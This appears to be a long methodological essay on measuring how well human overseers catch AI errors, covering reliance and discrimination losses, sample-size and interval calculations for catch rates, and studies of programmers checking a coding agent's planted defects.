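Always following the AI gives 70 right answers and always keeping the initial answer gives 30, so the baseline is 70. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only when the AI cites a clause, which gives 36 + 28 + 14 = 78 right answers. The value of rational complementation is therefore 8 points, and the appropriate reliance level is 80%.

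The handler follows the AI on only 60 claims. The best way to do that is to follow it on all 40 claims with a quoted clause and on 20 of the claims with a paraphrase. This would score 36 + 14 + 6 + 14 = 70, which happens to equal the baseline. The 6 comes from keeping the initial answer on the other 20 claims with a paraphrase. If the handler is no better than chance at choosing among claims with the same kind of reason, the pattern in the table gives a score of 66. Reliance loss is (78 − 70) / 8 = 1.0 and discrimination loss is (70 − 66) / 8 = 0.5. The total of 1.5 is above 1, so the handler did worse than the baseline.

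The handler nevertheless caught more errors than the ideal decision-maker would have. The AI was wrong on 30 claims, and the handler rejected 18 of those answers (60%). The ideal decision-maker would have rejected only 14 (47%), but it would also have rejected only 6 correct answers, while the handler rejected 22.

If letting 16 errors through is unacceptable, the organisation can give handlers better information or change the payoffs. For example, if handlers also lost two points for following a wrong AI answer, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only when it quoted a clause. The appropriate reliance level would fall to 40%, and the ideal decision-maker would catch 26 of the 30 errors.

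The losses do not predict what an intervention would achieve. If a reminder to trust the AI led the handler to accept 20 of the 40 rejected answers at random, the score would rise only from 66 to 68, not by the eight points that a reliance loss of 1.0 seems to imply. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. They also note that discrimination loss can arise when people misjudge either the AI's chances of being right or their own.

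### What the framework found in two earlier experiments

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked overseers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In each version of the experiment, 80 overseers judged 20 reviews each. Unaided overseers were right 51.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Showing overseers the AI's verdict raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Showing the verdict with influential words highlighted raised it to 72.5%, and showing the verdict with the AI's accuracy instead of the highlights raised it to 74.6%. Lai and Tan concluded that people trusted the AI more and performed better when the display emphasized its predictions more.

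Guo and colleagues found that overseers scored below the baseline in every version of the experiment that included the AI's verdicts, and that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. People's unaided answers were so close to guesses that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little from them. Overseers also rejected the AI's verdicts so often that they would have scored below the baseline even if they had rejected the same number in the best possible cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

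They also report that the accuracy statement and the highlighted words produced similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. They suggest that the statement helped overseers tell when the AI was the better guide. That explanation is doubtful, because every review carried the same 87% figure, which could not point to particular errors. The difference may still be real. In Lai and Tan's own analysis, overseers who saw the accuracy statement followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones, but those who saw the highlighted words did not.

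In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier examples, including Lai and Tan's, and found none in which people with an AI outperformed the AI alone. To give people more room to improve on the AI, they therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one of these tasks, a set of 20 four-option reasoning questions from a practice book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, and unaided people averaged 67% in a pilot study.

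About 100 overseers took part in each version. All those with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw explanations for one or two of the possible answers. In every version with AI help, overseers did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which suggested that overseers relied on the AI too much.

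Guo and colleagues agree that these overseers followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but they found that this lowered scores very little. Following the AI too often has little effect on scores if the extra cases are close to toss-ups. Nearly all of the gap between the observed scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. They conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail rather than adjust their overall level of trust.

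A weakness of both reanalyses is that the overseers who saw the AI's output had not given initial answers, because separate groups had worked with and without the AI. The human answers therefore have to come from other people. As a result, the "reliance level" measures how often overseers sided with the AI when it disagreed with someone else's answer. The overseers had never seen that answer, but the ideal decision-maker could use it.

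A third reanalysis covered an experiment by Fogliato and others on predicting re-arrest, in which some overseers answered before seeing the AI's prediction. They had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

### Estimating the benchmark without using hindsight

The insurance example has only three kinds of disagreement and plenty of claims of each kind. Real cases are harder to group. Every hotel review is different, so the data do not show how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark.

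They calculate the upper limit by treating every distinct case as its own kind. The ideal decision-maker then always picks a right answer if either source gave one, because the data already show which answers were right. This is overfitting, because accidents of one dataset are counted as patterns that someone could have known in advance. The estimate therefore relies on the same hindsight that Guo and colleagues object to in outcome grading.

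Overfitting can also change which loss looks larger. If each of the handler's 100 claims were its own kind, the benchmark would rise from 78 to 100, and the best score at 60% reliance would rise from 70 to 90. The handler's reliance loss would then fall from 1.0 to 0.33, while the discrimination loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Schoeffer and colleagues also get a maximum of 90, because they derive their range from accuracy and agreement alone, without assuming anything about what the overseer could have known.

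The main results of the reanalyses use this upper limit. This does not undermine the conclusion about Lai and Tan's experiment, because the possible gain was small even though overfitting exaggerates it. It matters more for the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where overfitting would tend to produce the large discrimination loss and small reliance loss that Guo and colleagues report.

For the lower limit, Guo and colleagues use an algorithm to group similar cases into clusters, then find the better source for each cluster. They choose the number of clusters by testing the resulting choices on data not used for the grouping. Clusters that are too broad hide real differences between cases. For example, if claims with a paraphrased clause were merged with claims that have no clause, following the AI would be best in every cluster. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, so Δ would be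 zero and the losses could not be calculated.

The main conclusions also held under the lower limit. But Guo and colleagues describe splitting the experimental data at random, and all of Bansal and colleagues' overseers answered the same 20 questions. Unless the split kept all answers to a question together, the same questions would appear in both parts of the data, and the check could miss overfitting to particular questions. Discrimination loss is still a plausible main cause of the shortfall, but 20 questions are too few to estimate its size confidently.

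*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with judgements on 3,957 items that included factual claims, plans by AI agents and possible deception by AI models. Groups of three unaided people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Using hindsight to choose the right answer whenever either the group or the model had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

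Shi and colleagues then tried to capture some of that gain with rules that chose between the human and AI answers, mostly from how confident each source was. They fitted the rules on some items and tested them on others. Across 260 combinations of dataset, source and confidence measure, even the rules that did best on the test items in each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Someone who studied the content of each item might do better, but the 12.7-point gain available in hindsight is clearly not a fair target for an overseer.

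A score above the baseline also doesn't prove that an overseer has any skill. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that makes ten two-choice recommendations, seven of them right. An overseer who follows seven of the ten at random and overrides the other three has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. Guo and colleagues recommend repeatedly resampling the data to see how much all the scores vary.

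### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Like RAIR and RSR, the framework does not count mistakes that the overseer and the AI share. An overseer with no reliance loss and no discrimination loss could still let most of the AI's errors through.

The ideal decision-maker also cannot give an answer that differs from both the AI's and the human's. Suppose the AI values a damaged roof at £8,000, the handler says £12,000 and the true figure is £10,000. Either estimate is off by £2,000, but their average is correct. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not suit numerical answers like these. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing between two predictions from exchanging information, which can lead to an answer neither side began with.

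*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) goes further, with a theorem that choosing between the human's and the AI's answer can never achieve complementarity. The theorem is consistent with the insurance example, where choosing well scores 78 and the better source alone scores 70, because it uses a stricter standard. It requires the joint answer to improve on the better of the two answers case by case, which is impossible if the joint answer is always one of them. Guo and colleagues require only a higher total than either source achieves alone.

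Overseers can often investigate further before they decide. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the expected cost of delegating a task, verifying the result, asking for help and taking over. The experiments tested language models, but the same calculation works for a human overseer. Suppose a claims handler could settle any disagreement for certain with a check that deducts 0.2 points from the score. Checking would be worthwhile unless the AI quoted a clause. The ideal score would rise from 78 to 84 after deductions for 60 checks.

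Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, remove the restriction to two answers. They measure how much a piece of information could add to what an agent's decisions already reflect:

1. Train a model to predict the correct answer from the agent's decisions alone.
2. Train a second model on the decisions and the extra information together.
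3. Choose the action with the highest expected payoff under each model, and compare the average payoffs.

They advise testing the models on data not used for training, to avoid overfitting.

In the insurance example, the AI was right on 48 of the 60 claims where the handler followed its answer and on 22 of the 40 where the handler did not. Someone who knew only which answers the handler had followed would do best by following the AI every time, which scores 70. Also knowing what kind of reason the AI gave would raise the best possible score by eight points, to 78.

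This measure can help with choosing an AI or designing its explanations. In the 2025 paper's online experiment, people improved more with an AI whose predictions contained more information missing from their own decisions. They also improved more when a standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction came with a second one highlighting this missing information. The measure still describes what an ideal user could gain, a limitation that *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges for an earlier version of the method.

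Real users can even do worse with more information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of AI help as the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using it badly. The paper focuses on correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence although the advice draws on facts they already know. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds and a blood test makes a disease 75% likely. If an AI that has read only the same test also estimates 75%, the doctor should stay at 75%, but will arrive at 90% if they count the test twice.

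In their model, people who make this mistake still benefit from an AI that shares little of their information. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and with high overlap it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. These results are mathematical, not experimental, but they suggest a possible cause of discrimination loss. Experimenters can test for it by varying how much evidence the AI and the overseer share.

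## How many wrong outputs a study needs

Only wrong outputs count towards the catch rate, so even a large study of an accurate AI can leave that rate very uncertain. Suppose overseers judge 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 99% of the time, and reject 50 of the 990 right outputs and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. The false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 7%. (Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.) The catch rate is 70%, but its interval runs from about 40% to 89%. If overseers instead caught 70 of 100 wrong outputs, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

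The number of participants is a poor guide to how much a study can establish about the catch rate. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited 309 people on average, but each person may see only a few errors. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 overseers answered four questions each, and the AI was wrong on one of the four. A comparison between two groups of about 96 overseers therefore used only about 96 judgements of wrong outputs per group.

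### Calculating the interval

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* judgements is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 7 out of 10 it gives 42% to 98%. For 10 out of 10 it gives 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty after only ten judgements. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this method in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated scores for language models, where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

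They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, used for the figures above, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The other is Bayesian and starts by treating every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After an overseer catches *S* of *N* errors, the catch rate follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For 7 catches out of 10 errors, the interval is 39% to 89%.

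Both methods give sensible answers when an overseer catches every error or none. An overseer who catches all 10 errors has a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% and a Bayesian interval of 72% to 99.8%. For a perfect score on *n* errors, the lower end of the Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), so catching 50 out of 50 raises the lower end only to 93%. An overseer who catches none of 10 errors could still have a true catch rate of 28%.

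Adding half an error, as in the correction for d′, keeps the z-scores finite but does not express this uncertainty, so a study that uses the correction should still publish the raw counts and an interval. Stated probabilities need a similar adjustment if the analysis uses log-odds, which are infinite at 0% and 100%. Recchia and colleagues changed probabilities below 1% to 1% and those above 99% to 99%. Logistic regression has the same problem when one group catches every error. One solution is a Bayesian version that treats extremely large effects as unlikely.

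### A sample-size calculation

Suppose researchers expect an aid to raise the catch rate from 50% to 65%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the aid really works that well. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 167 judgements on wrong outputs per group. A slightly different version of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives 170. Halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the sample, so detecting a rise from 50% to 57.5% takes about 690 judgements per group.

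The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues was too small by this standard. The catch rate fell by about eight points from the plainest display to the richest. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 530 independent judgements of wrong verdicts per display, but the experiment had about 240.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because someone who spots one error is more likely than average to spot the next. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five wrong outputs per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the study needs about 300 judgements instead of the 167.

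| Wrong outputs per overseer | Multiplier | Judgements per group | Overseers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 167 | 167 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 300 | 60 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 470 | 47 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 800 | 40 |

Showing each overseer more errors reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns. If the correlation between one overseer's judgements is 0.2, those judgements can never provide more information than five independent ones, so each group needs at least 34 people. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study provides an estimate.

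In the insurance protocol, each handler in the main groups sees 10 wrong outputs, so detecting a 15-point rise would take about 47 handlers per group. In the group where each handler sees only 2 wrong outputs, the same precision would take about twice as many handlers, not five times as many, because judgements by the same handler are correlated and each extra one adds less information.

When errors are rare, people also have to read many more right outputs. Collecting 300 judgements on wrong outputs takes 1,200 judgements in all if a quarter of outputs are wrong, and 15,000 if 2% are. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 points either way takes 26,580 people if 5%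 of them have the disease. Only the 1,329 with the disease would contribute to the estimate.

Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by including more of the AI's errors than would occur naturally, as in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). The researchers preferred this to training a worse AI, whose errors and explanations would have been unrealistic.

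### Differences between errors

The design effect accounts for differences between people but not for differences between errors, which can be larger. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, and the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, questions varied about three times as much as people did.

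If every overseer judges the same *K* errors, the uncertainty in the average catch rate has three parts:

variance ≈ (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between errors ÷ *K*) + (remaining variance ÷ number of judgements)

Suppose the average catch rate is 50%, the within-person correlation is 0.2, and the catch rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If 60 overseers all judge the same five errors, the standard error is about 12 points. Ignoring differences between errors would wrongly give a figure below 4. Recruiting thousands more overseers would only reduce the standard error to about 11 points, because the study would still have just five errors. But if the same 60 people each judged five errors from a pool of 100, it would fall to about 4.4 points with no extra judgements.

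The law-school reasoning experiment by Bansal and colleagues included only seven wrong outputs. Small sets of cases are common elsewhere too. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a review of one area of psychology in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 cases for them to judge.

Testing two displays on the same errors removes part of the problem, since a hard error is then hard for both groups. But an aid may still help with some errors more than others. If the benefit averages 15 points with a standard deviation of 15 points between errors, a study with five errors has at best about 60% power, however many people take part. With 40 errors and the 300 judgements per group calculated above, power would be roughly 75%, slightly short of the target.

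Judd and colleagues therefore advise adding cases to a study when each person can judge only a few. If 30 people judge 15 cases each, they could all see the same 15, or each could see a different 15, which would take 450 cases. If 450 is impractical, researchers could divide the people into three groups of 10 and give each group its own 15 cases, for 45 in total. In a study of oversight, these case counts should include only wrong outputs.

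### Models with random effects

Researchers can allow for both kinds of variation in a mixed-effects model. A simple one for wrong outputs is

log-odds of catching the error = overall level + effect of the aid + person effect + error effect

The last two terms are random effects. The model treats the people and errors in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. A fuller version also lets the aid's benefit vary between errors. If the aid helps with only some errors, leaving this variation out makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

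Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring variation between cases can produce many false positives, and they think this explains many failed replications in psychology. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, running one analysis on averages per person and another on averages per case does not solve the problem.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a model in a study where 693 people judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI. The model has random effects for each person and each of the 678 texts. It also lets the effect of an explanation differ between AI-written and human-written texts, because a pilot study had suggested that some explanations favoured the answer "human". An oversight study could similarly let the effect differ between wrong and right outputs, which helps to separate discrimination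 from acceptance bias.

Random effects cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of errors. The errors need not be a strictly random sample, as *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out, but it must be reasonable to treat them as interchangeable with others the researcher could have used. If all the errors in a test are wrong dates, the model can support a conclusion about other wrong dates, but not about faulty reasoning. Five or six errors also provide very little information about how much errors vary. Dissanayake and colleagues, who used six defects, accordingly describe their overall findings as specific to those defects.

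### Bootstrapping by person and by case

Bootstrapping is another way to estimate uncertainty. The analyst draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the catch rate each time. The analyst should draw whole people, with all their judgements, and whole errors, with everyone's judgements on them, because drawing individual judgements would wrongly treat them as independent. If a new sample includes one overseer twice and one error three times, that overseer's judgement on that error counts six times.

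Resampling only the people shows how the result might change if other people judged the same errors, while resampling only the errors shows how it might change if the same people judged other errors. Resampling both accounts for both kinds of change, although the interval tends to be somewhat too wide. To compare two displays tested on the same errors, the analyst resamples each error together with both groups' judgements of it.

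Bootstrapping cannot make up for a shortage of errors. New samples drawn from five errors never include one that is harder than all five. If overseers caught all five, every new sample has a catch rate of 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small samples even when the judgements were independent.

### Planning the analysis of wrong outputs

A study of oversight should register the catch rate and the false-alarm rate as main outcomes before collecting data. Recchia and colleagues chose the size of their first experiment to test whether overseers with AI help would be more accurate overall than the AI, and for that test they had 85% power to detect a small effect. But the experiment had only about 96 judgements of wrong outputs per group, so a rise in catch rate had to be about 20 percentage points, for example from 50% to 70%, for them to have 80%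 power to detect it.

The plan should also include a simpler model in case the main one cannot be fitted. Some of the models Recchia and colleagues planned for their first experiment, with random effects for people and questions, failed to converge. They also reported simpler versions without those effects. For the second experiment, they specified in advance when they would switch to a simpler model.

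Researchers who look at wrong outputs only after finding no overall effect are testing a subgroup, and they could usually have tried many others, such as hard questions, experts or the second half of the session. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Even when an effect is real, a significant result from a small subgroup tends to exaggerate it. With 50 independent judgements per group and catch rates near 50%, a difference must be about 20 points to be significant, so a true gain of 5 points reaches significance only if chance makes it look about four times as large.

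Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure by the coding agent to make people check its next pieces of work more carefully. Overall, people caught 39% of hidden defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. But they caught 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

Those 11 judgements came from six people. Even if they were independent, the interval for that catch rate would run from 2% to 38%. A test that treated all the judgements as independent gave *p* = 0.023, while one that grouped each person's judgements gave *p* = 0.046. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and say the comparison may have been underpowered. Recchia and colleagues also found an improvement on wrong outputs in an exploratory analysis of their first experiment but not in their second, although the second tested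 a different aid.

### A checklist for published catch rates

1. How many judgements on wrong outputs is the rate based on, and how many people and different errors do they come from?
2. Does the interval allow for differences between people and between errors? If not, the true uncertainty is probably larger.
3. What was the false-alarm rate for the same overseers?
4. Do the errors resemble those that overseers would meet in use, and how common were they in the test?
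5. Did the researchers plan the analysis of wrong outputs before they saw the data?
6. If the study compares two groups, did both judge the same errors, and is there an interval for the difference between them?
7. If the study found no difference, is that interval narrow enough to rule out one that would matter?

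## Finding the step at which checking fails

In the coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, a catch rate of 39%. That rate doesn't show what went wrong in the other 43 cases. Some programmers may not have checked the code at all, while others may have tested the wrong thing, or found the problem and misread it. A reminder to check would help only those who had not checked. To find out which failure is common, an experimenter has to record what overseers do between receiving an output and accepting it.

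### Five steps from a defect to a fix

Each overseer had six short Python tasks. An AI agent wrote a function for each one, and the overseer could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The overseer could hand over the function once it passed a set of automated checks. Overseers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Two of each overseer's functions were correct, two had a planted defect that the checks caught, and two had a planted defect that the checks missed.

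In one task, the agent's function added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a cancelled charge would reveal this, but testing with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues went through each overseer's messages, test inputs and edits to see how far each one got in checking.

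| Step | Example from the refund task | Tasks that reached it | Misses at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking further | Does anything beyond the compulsory checks | 65 of 71 | 6 |
| Checking something relevant | Tests how the code handles cancellations or refunds | 40 | 23 |
| Producing evidence that exposes the error | Runs a charge and an equal refund | 35 | 5 |
| Recognising the error | Sees that the total should be zero | 30 | 5 |
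| Acting on it | Corrects the refund logic | 26 | 4 |

Overseers fixed two more defects without a relevant test on record, which brings the total to 28.

More than half of the misses came from generic checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In six tasks, overseers relied on the compulsory checks alone. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same habit among experienced developers, who assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

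The record gives a rough idea of what different remedies could achieve. Overseers would have fixed about three more defects if the six tasks without extra checking had gone as well as the other 65. They would have fixed about 15 more if the 23 tasks with only generic checking had gone as well as those with a relevant check. The second estimate is probably too high, because people who think of a relevant test tend to be better programmers, and more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%.

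The largest loss is also at the step that is hardest to observe. If someone silently reads the refund logic and misjudges it, the log doesn't record this, so their checking may look generic. Coding the messages and tests also took judgement, and two researchers who independently coded the same sample agreed on 75% of it.

### When the evidence is already on the screen

Research on automation includes an earlier example of this kind of record. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on gauges and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew which readings each student had opened, and they also knew which ones would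 expose a wrong diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 18 overseers followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second, the simulation stopped as soon as overseers decided, and they had to report what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 followed a wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly say what they showed, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. But recall is an imperfect test of attention, since four of the 77 overseers who caught the error could not remember all the readings either.

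Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 overseers who missed the error had opened all the evidence against it. In the coding study, overseers had produced such evidence in only 9 of the 43 misses. A likely reason is that the capsule's overseers had practised diagnosing its faults and knew which gauges to open, whereas the programmers had to invent a test. The step that causes the most misses in one kind of work may therefore cause few in another.

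### After feedback and after a visible failure

The programmers saw the results for their first three solutions before they started the other three. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

| | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked further | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant | 50% | 63% |
| Produced revealing evidence | 42% | 57% |
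| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Overseers improved most clearly in how they interpreted their evidence. When they had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After adjusting for task difficulty, only the rises in recognition and in fixes were statistically significant. A count of who did extra checking would have shown no improvement.

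The feedback may have caused this, but practice may have too, because nobody did the second round without feedback. Each person also did the three kinds of task in the same order both times, so an overseer who remembered which solution had failed in the first round could have guessed which one to examine in the second. One overseer said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a "trap" and check more thoroughly.

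Overseers also seemed briefly more alert after a defect that made the checks fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight afterwards, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. This difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but it is still tentative. Dissanayake and colleagues report a 40% catch rate for all 35 defects, which would be 14 catches, but the two groups add up to 13. One more catch in the smaller group would double its rate.

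Manzey and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect. Overseers who received a wrong diagnosis at the start of a two-hour session later opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who did not, and the difference persisted. Including shorter sessions, 2 of 44 overseers with an early failure followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of 44 without one.

Alertness may also be specific to the kind of failure that caused it. In the experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), some overseers learned in training that the aid could fail to raise an alarm. They became more careful about alarms but checked the aid's diagnoses no more than before, and followed wrong ones just as often. In the coding study, the visible failures were crude, such as a function that returned nothing, while the hidden defects were subtle mistakes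 of logic.

### What a missing false-alarm rate leaves open

Dissanayake and colleagues do not report what overseers did with the 72 correct functions, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Overseers may have tried to fix code that worked, or spent a long time looking for faults that weren't there.

This matters less here than in a study where overseers only accept or reject. Nobody can correct the refund logic through suspicion alone, so a fix is good evidence that the overseer found the defect. But suspicion could still explain much of the rise in recognition from 31% to 54% in the second round, because people who expect a fault search harder. If the share of correct functions in which overseers believed they had found a defect had also risen, from 10% to 25%, d′ would have stayed the same. The study therefore shows that overseers found more defects after the first round, but not that they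 became better at telling faulty code from sound code.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with an AI-written assertion for every function. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers recognized 49% of the incorrect assertions as incorrect (the catch rate) and misjudged 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate).

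Kaufman and colleagues conclude that programmers are much better at recognising correct assertions than incorrect ones, but the gap between the two scores measures acceptance bias, because an overseer who accepted everything would score 100% on correct assertions and 0% on incorrect ones. The pooled rates give a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.6 and a c (threshold) of about 0.3. With the same discrimination and a neutral threshold, these overseers would still have been right only about 62% of the time on each kind of assertion.

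A catch rate can be misleading on its own, as two of the functions show. For a function that returned the items two lists have in common, overseers rejected the incorrect assertion 10% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. For "match_parens", they rejected both about 82% of the time. They could not tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one in either case, yet the catch rate looks very poor for the first function and excellent for the second. These percentages are imprecise because each assertion had only about 14 judgements on average.

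Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. They decided that an assertion was wrong in 29 of the 50 cases, and in 18 of those they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. An overseer who never becomes suspicious may therefore never look for such evidence. Intuition was unreliable, as the programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on it at least partly.

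### Noticing an error without acting on it

Dong and colleagues planted false scores among an AI's assessments of teaching videos and recorded separately whether experts noticed them and whether they acted. The experts first scored the videos alone. After seeing the AI's scores, they rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5 and could revise their own.

The experts' average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.77. But they revised their own score in only 21% of judgements on planted errors, little more than the 17% on correct scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

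However, an expert whose first score was sound was right to leave it unchanged when the AI offered a false one. About 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score, or roughly 11 of 312 judgements, so the planted errors seldom misled experts into a worse rating.

The revision rate would mean something different if the AI's score stood unless an expert changed it, because any error that an expert noticed but left alone would remain in the final result. The meaning of a revision count depends on the workflow, so the last step recorded should be whether the error is still in the final result.

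### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

Sending the cases that overseers were unsure about to someone else would have failed in the coding study, because overseers were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. The overseers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

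Confidence can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the person is right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who believes they got 75% of the answers right and did. Confidence can also distinguish right judgements from wrong ones by being higher when the person is right. *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that people can be well calibrated on average by stating their usual success rate every time, but their confidence then doesn't help identify which judgements are right.

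The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and an overseer who always gives 50% as their confidence scores 0.25. In the next table, three invented overseers each make 100 judgements and get 70 right.

| Overseer | Stated confidence | Average confidence | Brier score |
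|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| D | 90% on 50 judgements (45 right), 50% on the others (25 right) | 70% | 0.17 |
| E | 100% on 50 judgements (45 right), 80% on the others (25 right) | 90% | 0.22 |

C and D are both calibrated. E is overconfident by 20 percentage points and has the worst Brier score, yet E's confidence is far more useful than C's for deciding what to recheck. A second person who rechecked E's 50 less confident judgements would find 25 of the 30 mistakes, the same as for D. C's ratings don't show which judgements are more likely to be wrong. A study should therefore report calibration and separation individually as well as any combined score.

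The simplest measure of separation is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses this measure among others. The difference is about 19 points for D but only about 10 for E, who has the same doubts but reports them within a narrower part of the scale. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that people's general response habits also distort ordinary correlations between confidence and accuracy. They review alternatives based on signal detection theory, such as the area under a curve calculated from confidence ratings.

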